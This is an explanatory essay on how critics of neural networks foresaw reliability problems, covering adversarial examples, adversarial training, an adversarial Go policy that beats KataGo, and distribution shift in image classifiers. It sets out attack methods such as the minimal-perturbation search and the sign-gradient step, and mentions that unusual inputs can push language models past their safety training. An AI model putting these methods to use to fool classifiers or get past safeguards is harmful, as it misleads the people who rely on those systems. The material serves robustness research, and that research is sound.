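# Objections by displaced vision, speech and language experts that returned as AI reliability and safety problems

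## The experts whose methods were replaced, and how to judge their objections

Between about 2010 and 2020, neural networks replaced the leading methods in computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation and most other language processing. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, often millions, that a training procedure adjusts using examples. The older methods relied far more on people to decide which measurements mattered in an image or which rules turned an English sentence into a French one. Displaced experts are the researchers whose methods, though not necessarily whose jobs, neural networks replaced. Many of them doubted neural networks, as did some linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists. Their objections resemble problems that AI reliability and safety researchers now work on.

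### How the older systems worked

Around 2010, a vision system named the object in a photograph through a series of steps that people had designed. The program first took measurements, called hand-built features, at many points in the image. One common feature, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes around a point, in a form that varies little when the picture is resized or rotated. The program then condensed these measurements into one long list of numbers and passed it to a simple classifier, usually a support vector machine. In its basic form, a support vector machine multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to score each possible label. The labeled examples mattered mainly at this last step, where they set the weights.

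In rule-based translation, people worked mainly on dictionaries and grammar rules. To translate "the red car" into French, a system looks up each word, then applies one rule that puts color adjectives after the noun and another that makes the article agree with a feminine noun, giving "la voiture rouge". Linguists wrote the rules, and *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) describes how each new language pair or subject area required more of their work. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) calls neglect of context the method's worst drawback.

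A phrase-based statistical translator learned from large collections of sentences paired with human translations. From these pairs it estimated how often one phrase translated another, and it stored the results in a table of probabilities. A "phrase" here is any short run of words, whether or not it is a grammatical unit. To translate a new sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked up candidate translations for each, and searched for the combination and order with the best total score. Part of that score came from a separate language model, a set of statistics on which word sequences are common in the target language. The specialists in this method still chose the components and how they fitted together, but they no longer wrote translation rules, and they had displaced the experts who did.

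A neural network removes the need for most of this design work. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its own weights, adds them up, and passes the sum x through a fixed curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training goes through the examples repeatedly, comparing the network's output with the right answer and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. The lower layers come to compute useful features that nobody specified. In translation, one network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and another produces the output piece by piece, choosing each piece according to its probability given the source and everything written so far. Neither uses a phrase table or a grammar. Because the weights come from examples, the network's behavior depends heavily on the training distribution, meaning the kinds of data it learned from and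 how often each kind appeared.

### When neural networks took over

Speech recognition changed first. The older recognizers described short slices of sound with engineered coefficients, used a Gaussian mixture model to score how well each slice fitted each speech sound, and followed the sequence of sounds with a hidden Markov model. From 2009, neural networks had some success on small tests. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) pooled results from four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. On the Switchboard task, which uses recorded telephone conversations, replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. An older-style system needed nearly seven times as much training data to reach 18.6%. At first, the networks replaced only the Gaussian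 mixtures, and the hidden Markov models stayed.

In vision, the change came in a single contest. The ImageNet challenge gave every team about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, allowed five guesses per test image, and counted an error when none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-built features and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, now known as AlexNet, which worked directly on the color values of the pixels. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later, the vast majority of entries were deep networks, which have many layers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate fell to 2.25% by 2017,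 while a trained human's is about 5%.

Translation followed in 2016. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) recounts that in the main research contest of 2016, human judges preferred neural systems to phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions where teams had entered both. That September, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported that Google's neural network made 60% fewer errors on average than its phrase-based product, though the test used isolated, simple sentences. A month later SYSTRAN, a long-established translation company, put neural demonstration systems for 32 language pairs online, as described in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Crego, Kim and colleagues, 2016).

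New models began to replace older methods for most other language tasks in 2018, when Google released BERT and OpenAI released the first GPT. Both used the transformer, a network design Google researchers had introduced the year before. They displaced researchers who already used neural networks as well as those who did not. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that when he tried GPT-3 in 2020, he thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a doctoral student five years. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, many researchers' problems "just disappeared" in a day.

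### Who objected, and to what

Vision researchers voiced doubts from the start. In *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), an anonymous vision researcher describes Krizhevsky presenting AlexNet at a conference in October 2012. Leading figures protested that the approach could not work. Someone asked whether the model's answer would stay the same if the image moved, and by this account Krizhevsky did not understand the question. The researcher recalled that the field expected its members to explain why every step was there, and that a "big black box" then beat them all. This colorful recollection dates from more than five years after the event and gets some numbers wrong (it gives the network 100 million parameters). It does show that these researchers saw explanation as part of good work before anyone needed it as an argument against a rival.

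Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu gave a more considered version in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, published in The Gradient in 2019. They recalled "enormous disagreement" about deep networks at a 2011 workshop Yuille helped organize, where the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun predicted that everyone would soon use them. They granted that LeCun was right, but described what they thought was still wrong and argued for compositional models, which represent a scene explicitly as parts and rules for combining them. In language research, Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin told Quanta Magazine that he still does not think the transformer is conceptually the right model, but that he had not realized what it could do with a lot of data.

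A second group of critics had no competing product to lose. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, traces this criticism from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI researchers' claims from the 1960s on, to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that networks could at best serve as the machinery on which a symbol-processing mind runs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published ten challenges to deep learning in 2018. The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Chauvet, writing two years before GPT-3, sees a pattern of early success, philosophical critique and then difficulty or stagnation that repeats about every thirty years.

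The two groups overlap somewhat. Linguists wrote the rules for the old translators, and one of the 26 language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) spoke of colleagues from linguistics departments who left the field because its focus on machine learning alienated them. The difference still matters when reading the objections. A displaced expert had a stake in the outcome, but also long experience of where systems fail at the task. An allied critic usually had a theory of language or mind to defend. Neither fact makes an objection true or false. Researchers who used the new methods also found faults in them. Wu and colleagues listed slowness, trouble with rare words and untranslated parts of sentences as weaknesses of neural translation, and the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a recurring phase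 in which a new method's users turn to studying its flaws once the easy gains are gone.

The critics made five main objections:

- Networks are brittle, so that a change which would not trouble a person can turn a right answer into a wrong one.
- Networks rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what the task is about.
- Nobody can explain why a network gives the answer it gives.
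- Language models handle the form of words without any grasp of what the words mean.
- Networks cannot recombine what they know to deal with new arrangements of familiar parts.

### Four questions for every case

Benchmark results alone cannot settle these objections, because the benchmarks were part of the dispute. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that ImageNet changed how the field judged methods as well as which method it used. Researchers came to compare systems where data and computing power were plentiful, which is where deep networks do best, and to weigh accuracy more than robustness or ease of interpretation. However, some researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues credited benchmarks with moving the field away from techniques that people liked for their elegance but that performed poorly. Still, higher accuracy does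 not refute a critic who says that a system is accurate for the wrong reasons, so judging these objections requires four more specific questions.

One way to judge an objection is to ask whether the critics stated it before the evidence came in, and precisely enough to be wrong. Almost any system fails somewhere, and it is easy to say afterwards that one saw it coming. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he expected GPT-3 to fail a set of logic questions, which would show that it was a "party trick". After trying repeatedly, he admitted to his group that it was much more than that. His expectation was specific enough for his tests to count against it. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered a reaction from a 2017 workshop on the transformer, that it was "all just hacks", which was too vague to test in this way.

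If the older method had the same fault, the objection may still be a good one about the task, or about learning from data in general, but it gives no reason to prefer the older method. Comparing the two methods can be awkward for both sides. Wu and colleagues called design choices inside phrase-based translators "brittle" and counted avoiding them as an advantage of neural networks.

The next test of an objection is whether the fault it identified shrank with scale, meaning growth in model size, training data and computing power. Scale is older than the current models. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) looks back to the large statistical language models that entered translation in 2005. Growth has since sped up. Dotan and Milli reproduce an OpenAI estimate that the computing power behind landmark systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and every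 3.4 months after it. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalled that after BERT most people assumed transformers would not get much better without new breakthroughs. But Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, put the share of good answers on commonsense knowledge at near zero for GPT-2 and about two-thirds for GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. A fault that shrinks like this as models grow was a fault of small models. If accuracy rises but the fault does not shrink, the critics had found a problem that scale does not fix.

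Displaced experts usually proposed a remedy, so the last question is whether it fixed the fault they had identified. Yuille and Liu expected compositional models to cope with new arrangements of objects and to make errors easier to diagnose, but conceded that such models are hard to learn because the program must find both the building blocks and the grammar. Critics can be right about a fault and wrong about how to fix it. But if plain networks later lose the fault without the remedy, the critics were probably wrong about its cause as well.

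### Two verdicts and two kinds of objection

An objection is borne out if the failure it predicted appeared and persists in current systems. For example, critics of rule-based translation, a method from the previous generation, complained that every new language pair took a great deal of expert work, and *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* still described that work as cumbersome and time-consuming in 2022. An objection is overtaken if the failure disappeared or became minor as systems improved. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that neural translators had been less accurate than phrase-based ones, especially with very large training sets, but reported in the same paper that a neural system was now more accurate.

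The evidence needed to judge an objection depends on what the critic claimed. A capability-ceiling objection holds that a kind of system cannot do a certain thing at all, so clear and repeatable success at that thing is enough to defeat it. Yuille and Liu came close to making such an objection when they called it "highly unlikely" that deep networks in their current form could deal with the combinatorial explosion of possible images. They argued that no dataset could ever be large enough to represent this variety. Ten objects that can each stand in any of ten places allow ten billion arrangements, even with the lighting and viewpoint fixed, while the full ImageNet collection holds about 14 million pictures.

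A reliability-tail objection holds that a system which usually succeeds will still fail in some cases, often unpredictably. The same article gives the example of babies sitting in the road, who almost never appear in the datasets behind self-driving cars. A good average does not answer this objection. An error rate of 2.25% on ImageNet means about one error in 44 images, on test pictures much like the training pictures, and does not measure how a system handles babies in roads. Yuille and Liu therefore wanted tests that look for the worst cases. Since every system and every person sometimes fails, a reliability-tail objection is testable only if the critic specifies the kind of input that will cause the failure or how often the failure will happen.

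## Small changes that fool image classifiers

The best-known evidence that neural networks are brittle is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too small to see. Neural network researchers, rather than their critics, reported such images in 2013. Earlier skeptics had warned of other failures, and people studying junk mail had come closest to anticipating this one.

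### What the early warnings covered

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat made a statistical case against neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), twenty years before AlexNet. They divided a learning program's error into two parts. Bias comes from assuming the wrong kind of rule, and variance comes from depending too much on the particular examples in the training set. A neural network assumes little, so its bias is low, but its variance stays high unless it has a great many examples. They thought that a large enough training set for a task such as reading handwritten characters in every style, size and lighting "exists only in theory", and that people would have to build the important generalizations into the machine.

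This was too pessimistic about what networks could learn, as AlexNet's success on ImageNet showed. AlexNet did have some help of the kind Geman and colleagues recommended. Its lower layers apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so the network doesn't have to learn each pattern again in each place.

The critics expected networks to fail far from their training examples, where the answers could be largely arbitrary. They also expected networks to extend what they had learned by "continuity", giving similar answers to similar inputs, and complained that this would not be enough for hard problems. Adversarial examples break the continuity that the critics took for granted, because a small change to the input produces a different answer.

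In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (2008), Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo criticized the tests that vision researchers used. They built a deliberately crude model of the first stage of visual processing in the brain, with 96 filters that respond to stripes of various widths and directions, and fed its output to a linear classifier. On Caltech101, a standard set of photographs in 102 categories, the model got 61% right after 15 training images per category, as good as or better than five leading systems. They then tested it on just two categories, cars and planes, using computer-drawn images in which they controlled the object's position, size and pose. As these varied more, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. This was a sound warning about the tests, though it concerned changes large enough for anyone to see.

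Security researchers got closer with their work on spam filters. A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of deliberate attacks on such programs to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones.

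*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) extended the idea to support vector machines and neural networks. Their method changes the input step by step in whatever direction lowers the classifier's score fastest, up to a fixed total change. They tried it on programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords. A linear support vector machine almost always let the file through after they added 5 to 10 keywords. Neural networks seemed much harder to fool at first, because their scores were so flat in places that the method had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues also made the files look more like legitimate ones, the networks failed much more often.

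In a smaller demonstration, the same method altered a handwritten 3 until a linear support vector machine classified it as a 7, although the image barely resembled a 7. The limit on the total change was equivalent to about six brightness steps per pixel, out of 255. The result was very nearly an adversarial image, and the classifier was of the type that computer vision was about to abandon. But Biggio and colleagues chose their limits to reflect an attacker's effort and did not ask whether a person could see the change. Geman, Pinto and their colleagues had warned of poor generalization, and the security researchers had warned of attackers, but none of these early works predicted that a classifier would misclassify a photograph that looks unaltered.

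### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper that also questioned whether single units in a network have a meaning of their own, went looking for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, was among them. They took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and set the following problem:

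minimize ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1.

Here r is the change to the image, ‖r‖ is its size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and f is the network's choice of label. The exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimized c‖r‖ plus a measure of how far the network was from giving the label l, where c is a constant. They tried different values of c until they found a small change that produced the wrong label.

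The search succeeded on every network for every image tested. Across 64 images given to AlexNet, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet classified all the altered pictures in the paper's illustration as ostriches.

They then tested whether changes made to fool one network would also fool another. They split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in half, trained networks on each half separately, and altered test digits as little as possible to fool a network from the first half. A network of the same design from the second half got 5.9% of these digits wrong, against 2.4% for digits with random noise of about the same strength. When they enlarged the changes by roughly 60%, it got 43% wrong, against 2.7% with equally strong noise. The blind spots were therefore not accidents of one training run,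 and an attacker could prepare images on one network and use them against another.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested simple linear classifiers that worked directly on the pixels. The table gives the average change per pixel, again on a scale from 0 to 1, that was enough to make each classifier get every training digit wrong. The penalty is a term in training that keeps the weights small.

| Classifier tested by Szegedy and colleagues | Errors on unaltered test digits | Change needed to fool it |
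|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The linear classifier with a light penalty was about as easy to fool as the networks, and it made more than four times as many errors on ordinary digits. A heavier penalty made it somewhat harder to fool but much less accurate. This comparison removes most of the argument for going back to the older classifiers. A little of it remains because the displaced vision systems used hand-built features rather than raw pixels, and an experiment on pixels does not measure how much protection those features gave.

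### Why such small changes work

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images sit in tiny pockets that are too improbable to appear often in a test set, but are scattered so densely that there is one near every image. Two of them soon proposed a simpler explanation with a new co-author. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes to a very large number of inputs add up to a large change in the classifier's output.

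A linear classifier for color images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three color values. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each input by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 1/255, so together they raise it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the classifier turns its score x into a probability with the curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), raising the score from −3 to 2.9 raises the probability from about 5% to 95%.

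Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Here that square root is about 388, so the total is 388 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. This explains how a classifier can tolerate a good deal of noise and still fail under a much fainter change chosen to mislead it. Photographs are easier to attack invisibly than small pictures because they have more inputs. Across the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the same aligned changes add up to only 0.03.

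A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought that it behaves almost linearly over short distances, partly because designers prefer units that are easy to train. To test this, they replaced the slow search with a single step. They computed, for each input, whether raising it would increase the network's error, and then moved every input by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

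change = ε × sign(slope of the error with respect to each input).

If networks were strongly curved, such a crude step should often fail to fool them. On handwritten digits, a step of ε = 0.25 is visible but leaves the digit readable. It made a linear classifier wrong 99.9% of the time and a neural network wrong 89.4% of the time. The network was also more confident in its mistakes, averaging 97.6% against the linear classifier's 79.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues called the criticism of deep networks on this point "somewhat misguided", because a deep network could in principle learn to ignore small changes around each training example and still tell the examples apart, which a linear classifier cannot do.

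The linear account explains how small changes add up better than it explains why networks trained on different images share the same weaknesses. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an answer in 2019, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). They argued that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see and a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they trained networks only on adversarial images. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat" in the training set. The whole set looked mislabeled to people, but networks trained on it did well on normal photographs, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about the labels.

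In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile patterns from the training images. Networks trained on the altered images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Buckner reports that several research groups, some of them skeptical at first, examined the findings, then replicated and extended them.

The two explanations are compatible, since a nearly linear model would add together many faint but useful patterns. Together they change the meaning of the objection. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network fooled in this way has learned something true about the images that people do not use and an attacker can easily forge. Many researchers had supposed that such a network had memorized noise in its training set.

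### Training on attacks, and what it costs

The most widely studied defense, adversarial training, follows directly from the attack. At each training step, a program first searches for the allowed change that makes the network's error as large as possible. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimize the average, over all examples, of

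max L(f(x + δ), y), taken over every change δ within the limit,

where y is the right label and L measures the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used their single-step attack for the search, and the network's error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Random noise did not work as a substitute. Networks trained with noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong, as the arithmetic of canceling changes would suggest. When the protected network did fail, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

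The treatment slightly improved accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits, but it lowers accuracy on harder images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 protected models listed by RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinary models on unaltered images. On average, the 30 protected ImageNet models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. They got 46.7% right under AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses to measure resistance. The gap on unaltered images was 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, although Bunzel estimated the ordinary accuracy from a related design for about three-quarters of those models. Only two of the 186 models did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

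These drawbacks matter to anyone deciding whether to use the defense. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the most resistant model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% correctly. The resistant model therefore makes roughly 13 times as many errors on the images that users normally supply, in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen. Bunzel complains that papers on robustness rarely include this comparison.

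### Whether scale removes the fault

CIFAR-10 is small enough for researchers to study what happens as models and training sets grow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect training images, the simplest formula is

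L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the error measure used in training, N the number of weights, and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The last term, E, does not.

The formulas helped them choose a better balance of model size and data, and their largest model reached 73.71% accuracy under attack, against a previous best of 71.07%. But the formulas predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90% however much computing anyone used. Reaching that level would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The forecast extrapolates to roughly a billion times the computing used in the largest training run behind it, and it covers one dataset and one family of networks, so there is little reason to trust the exact ceiling. There is better evidence that progress is slow. The highest accuracy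 under attack among the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 75.28%, from a model no newer than 2024. These tests allow each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its full range. Without an attack, the best accuracy on the same pictures has been above 99% since 2019.

Models that take both images and text are also vulnerable. Many of them process images with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions from the web. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, found that CLIP's accuracy on one photograph collection fell to 0% under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. They then replaced parts of CLIP, one after another, with the matching parts of an adversarially trained copy. Replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack to 55%, and also replacing one component of the next layer raised it to about 81%. The new first layer responded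 less to fine detail and more to broad shapes, which fits the idea that attacks exploit faint patterns. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell as they added the adversarially trained layers.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied complete systems that answer questions about pictures. Without protection, these systems scored close to zero under strong attacks. Adversarial training of an ordinary system worsened its performance, both with and without an attack. It helped only when the part that processes images had already gone through large-scale adversarial training on pictures and captions. Randomly distorting the incoming image also restored much of the lost performance, at least against an attacker who did not know about the distortions. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion weights,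 so their figures do not measure the strongest commercial systems of 2026. Unusual inputs can also cause language models to depart from their safety training.

Larger models and more data have helped, but far less than they helped ordinary accuracy. The fault that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 persists, and in that sense the skeptics were right that these classifiers are brittle. They deserve only part of the credit, since they did not foresee this form of brittleness and the simple classifiers of their own era had it too.

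### Are people fooled too?

Defenders of neural networks sometimes reply that human vision has adversarial examples too. Bartoldson and colleagues found some support for this when they examined their predicted ceiling. Three team members classified the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 images that their best network had got wrong. They averaged about 64% accuracy, well below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If they had classified all the remaining images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%, very close to the ceiling.

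Some of the altered images no longer showed what their labels said. The team judged 727 of them invalid, and in 39% of those the network and most of the human viewers made the same wrong choice. An image labelled "horse" that now looks like some other animal to everyone is a fault in the test. With the invalid images removed, the network scored 79.49% and the people an estimated 96.46%, which is still a gap of 17 points. However, the viewers were three researchers who knew the project. The attack had also targeted the network, so the results do not show how people would do against images designed to fool them.

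Images made to fool an adversarially trained network can mislead people even when they have plenty of time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues note that in earlier work, images made with ordinary networks misled people only when shown briefly. Buckner describes a 2019 experiment by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone in which people looked at meaningless patterns that networks confidently label as objects. When asked which label a computer would choose, they guessed right well above chance. They could see that a pattern resembled an object without believing that the object was there, a distinction the networks' outputs could not represent.

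Human and machine vision therefore overlap, and adversarial training seems to increase the overlap. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that this training does not make them the same. The study generated its images with four adversarially trained ImageNet models and evaluated 17 others. "People are fooled too" is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but not to the objection that a network calls an altered picture an ostrich when a person with time to look sees no change in it.

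### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

There are no arguments about labels in Go, because the rules determine who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat it.

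The attacking program's most effective trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, and then to surround KataGo's ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the pattern and beat KataGo without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked on other leading Go programs.

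A program that learns by playing against itself rarely meets these positions. They are not slightly altered versions of ordinary positions, so the linear account does not directly explain why the program fails in them. The case shows that a program can play at a very high level on average and still fail in a way that a person can learn to trigger on demand, as a reliability-tail objection predicts.

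KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair, as well as training the program in repeated rounds against new attackers and changing the design of its network. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks still used a ring of stones.

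## Image classifiers on photographs unlike their training data

An image classifier can also fail on an unaltered photograph. The photograph may come from a different source than the training images, or show a familiar object from an unfamiliar angle. Researchers call a difference between a model's training distribution and the data it is used on a distribution shift. A year before AlexNet, vision researchers measured how much such shifts hurt the performance of systems that used hand-built features.

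### The warning of 2011

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) asked people in their laboratories to match pictures with the photo collections they came from, and most got more than 75% right. They then trained a linear support vector machine to do the same task, using hand-built features of 1,000 images from each of twelve collections. It identified the right collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% expected by chance. Its accuracy showed no sign of leveling off as they added training images.

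Some of the program's success at telling the collections apart was expected, because one favored city streets and another landscapes. But when it saw only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it still identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet contained many racing cars. Collecting pictures through web searches also introduces biases. Torralba and Efros noticed that nearly all the mugs in Google's image results had their handles on the right.

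"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" tested how differences between photograph collections affect programs trained to pick out pictures containing a car. Each program learned from 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, all from one of six collections. Its score was average precision, which is high when a program ranks the pictures with cars above the rest. The programs averaged 53.4% on their own collections and 27.5% on the other five. The program trained on Caltech101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the one trained on PASCAL, a more varied collection, fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

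A single comparison of this kind can mislead because some collections are easier than others. For example, the program trained on ImageNet to find people did better on the other collections than on ImageNet. The overall averages avoid this problem because each collection counts equally as a familiar test and as an unfamiliar one.

Training pictures were less useful when they came from a different collection than the test. In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Torralba and Efros estimated that a car picture from the LabelMe collection was worth about a quarter of one from PASCAL on PASCAL's own test. Improving modestly on a classifier trained with 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 from LabelMe. They judged existing collections to be "better than nothing, but not by much" for real-world use.

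Torralba and Efros blamed the collections more than the programs. If every car in a collection is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable program will recognize a family car from the side. They conceded that people also learn to see in limited surroundings and cope well elsewhere. Their warning was about learning from collected pictures, not about neural networks, and it applied first to the methods that networks were about to replace.

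### The same fault in neural networks

*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) describes a test in which Yuille and Weichao Qiu moved a virtual camera around a sofa in a computer-drawn room. Faster R-CNN, a widely used network, had to find the sofa. Its average precision ranged from 0.1 to a perfect 1.0 depending on the camera's position, though a person would have recognized the sofa from every view. Yuille and Liu suspected that the training photographs overrepresented certain angles. The range compares the best and worst views of one sofa, so it does not measure how often detectors fail in ordinary rooms.

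Yuille and Liu supported their arithmetic about the number of possible scenes with an argument from learning theory. A program that chooses among many candidate rules may find one that fits its training data by luck, and it needs more data to guard against this. They concluded that an exponentially large set of rules requires an exponential amount of data. This is an overstatement, because in the standard result for a finite set of rules, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. A program choosing among 2^100 rules needs a number of examples roughly proportional to 100.

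Their practical complaint, that datasets miss rare events, does not depend on the theory. They wanted worst-case tests with changes that would not confuse a person, such as hiding part of an object or altering its surroundings. They expected changing surroundings to be less of a problem in medical images, where surroundings vary less. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum.

Even a very mild shift lowers accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in about the same years, and had paid workers check them under the original instructions. Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's first guess was correct for 56.5% of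 the original pictures and 44.0% of the new ones, and the best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

The accuracy of a system with hand-built features fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, a relative loss of almost a third, compared with 22% for AlexNet and 13% for the best network. Recht and colleagues wrote this system themselves, and it performed well below the best published version, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, the result does not support the idea that systems with hand-built features lost less accuracy.

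Each extra point of accuracy on the old test pictures came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If the scores had dropped because researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old pictures, as many people would have guessed, the newest models should have gained the least on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, scores returned almost exactly to their original level. Small decisions about which photographs to keep had therefore changed the scores by as much as about five years of research.

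ObjectNet, also from 2019, changes much more. Volunteers and paid helpers photographed household objects at home, against random backgrounds and from random angles. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced CLIP, reports that ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 32.6% on ObjectNet, a drop of 43.6 points. The categories in the two tests do not match perfectly, but the mismatch cannot account for most of the drop, since CLIP did far better on the same test.

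### CLIP and effective robustness

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions that OpenAI gathered from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, the training task was to pick an image's real caption out of 32,768 randomly chosen pieces of text. Training adjusted both networks so that an image and its caption got similar lists.

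CLIP can classify pictures without further training. A user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the program chooses the one whose list of numbers is closest to the image's. CLIP was therefore tested on ImageNet without training on any of its labeled examples. The table compares the best version of CLIP with ResNet-101, which has the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
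|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2, the test set by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
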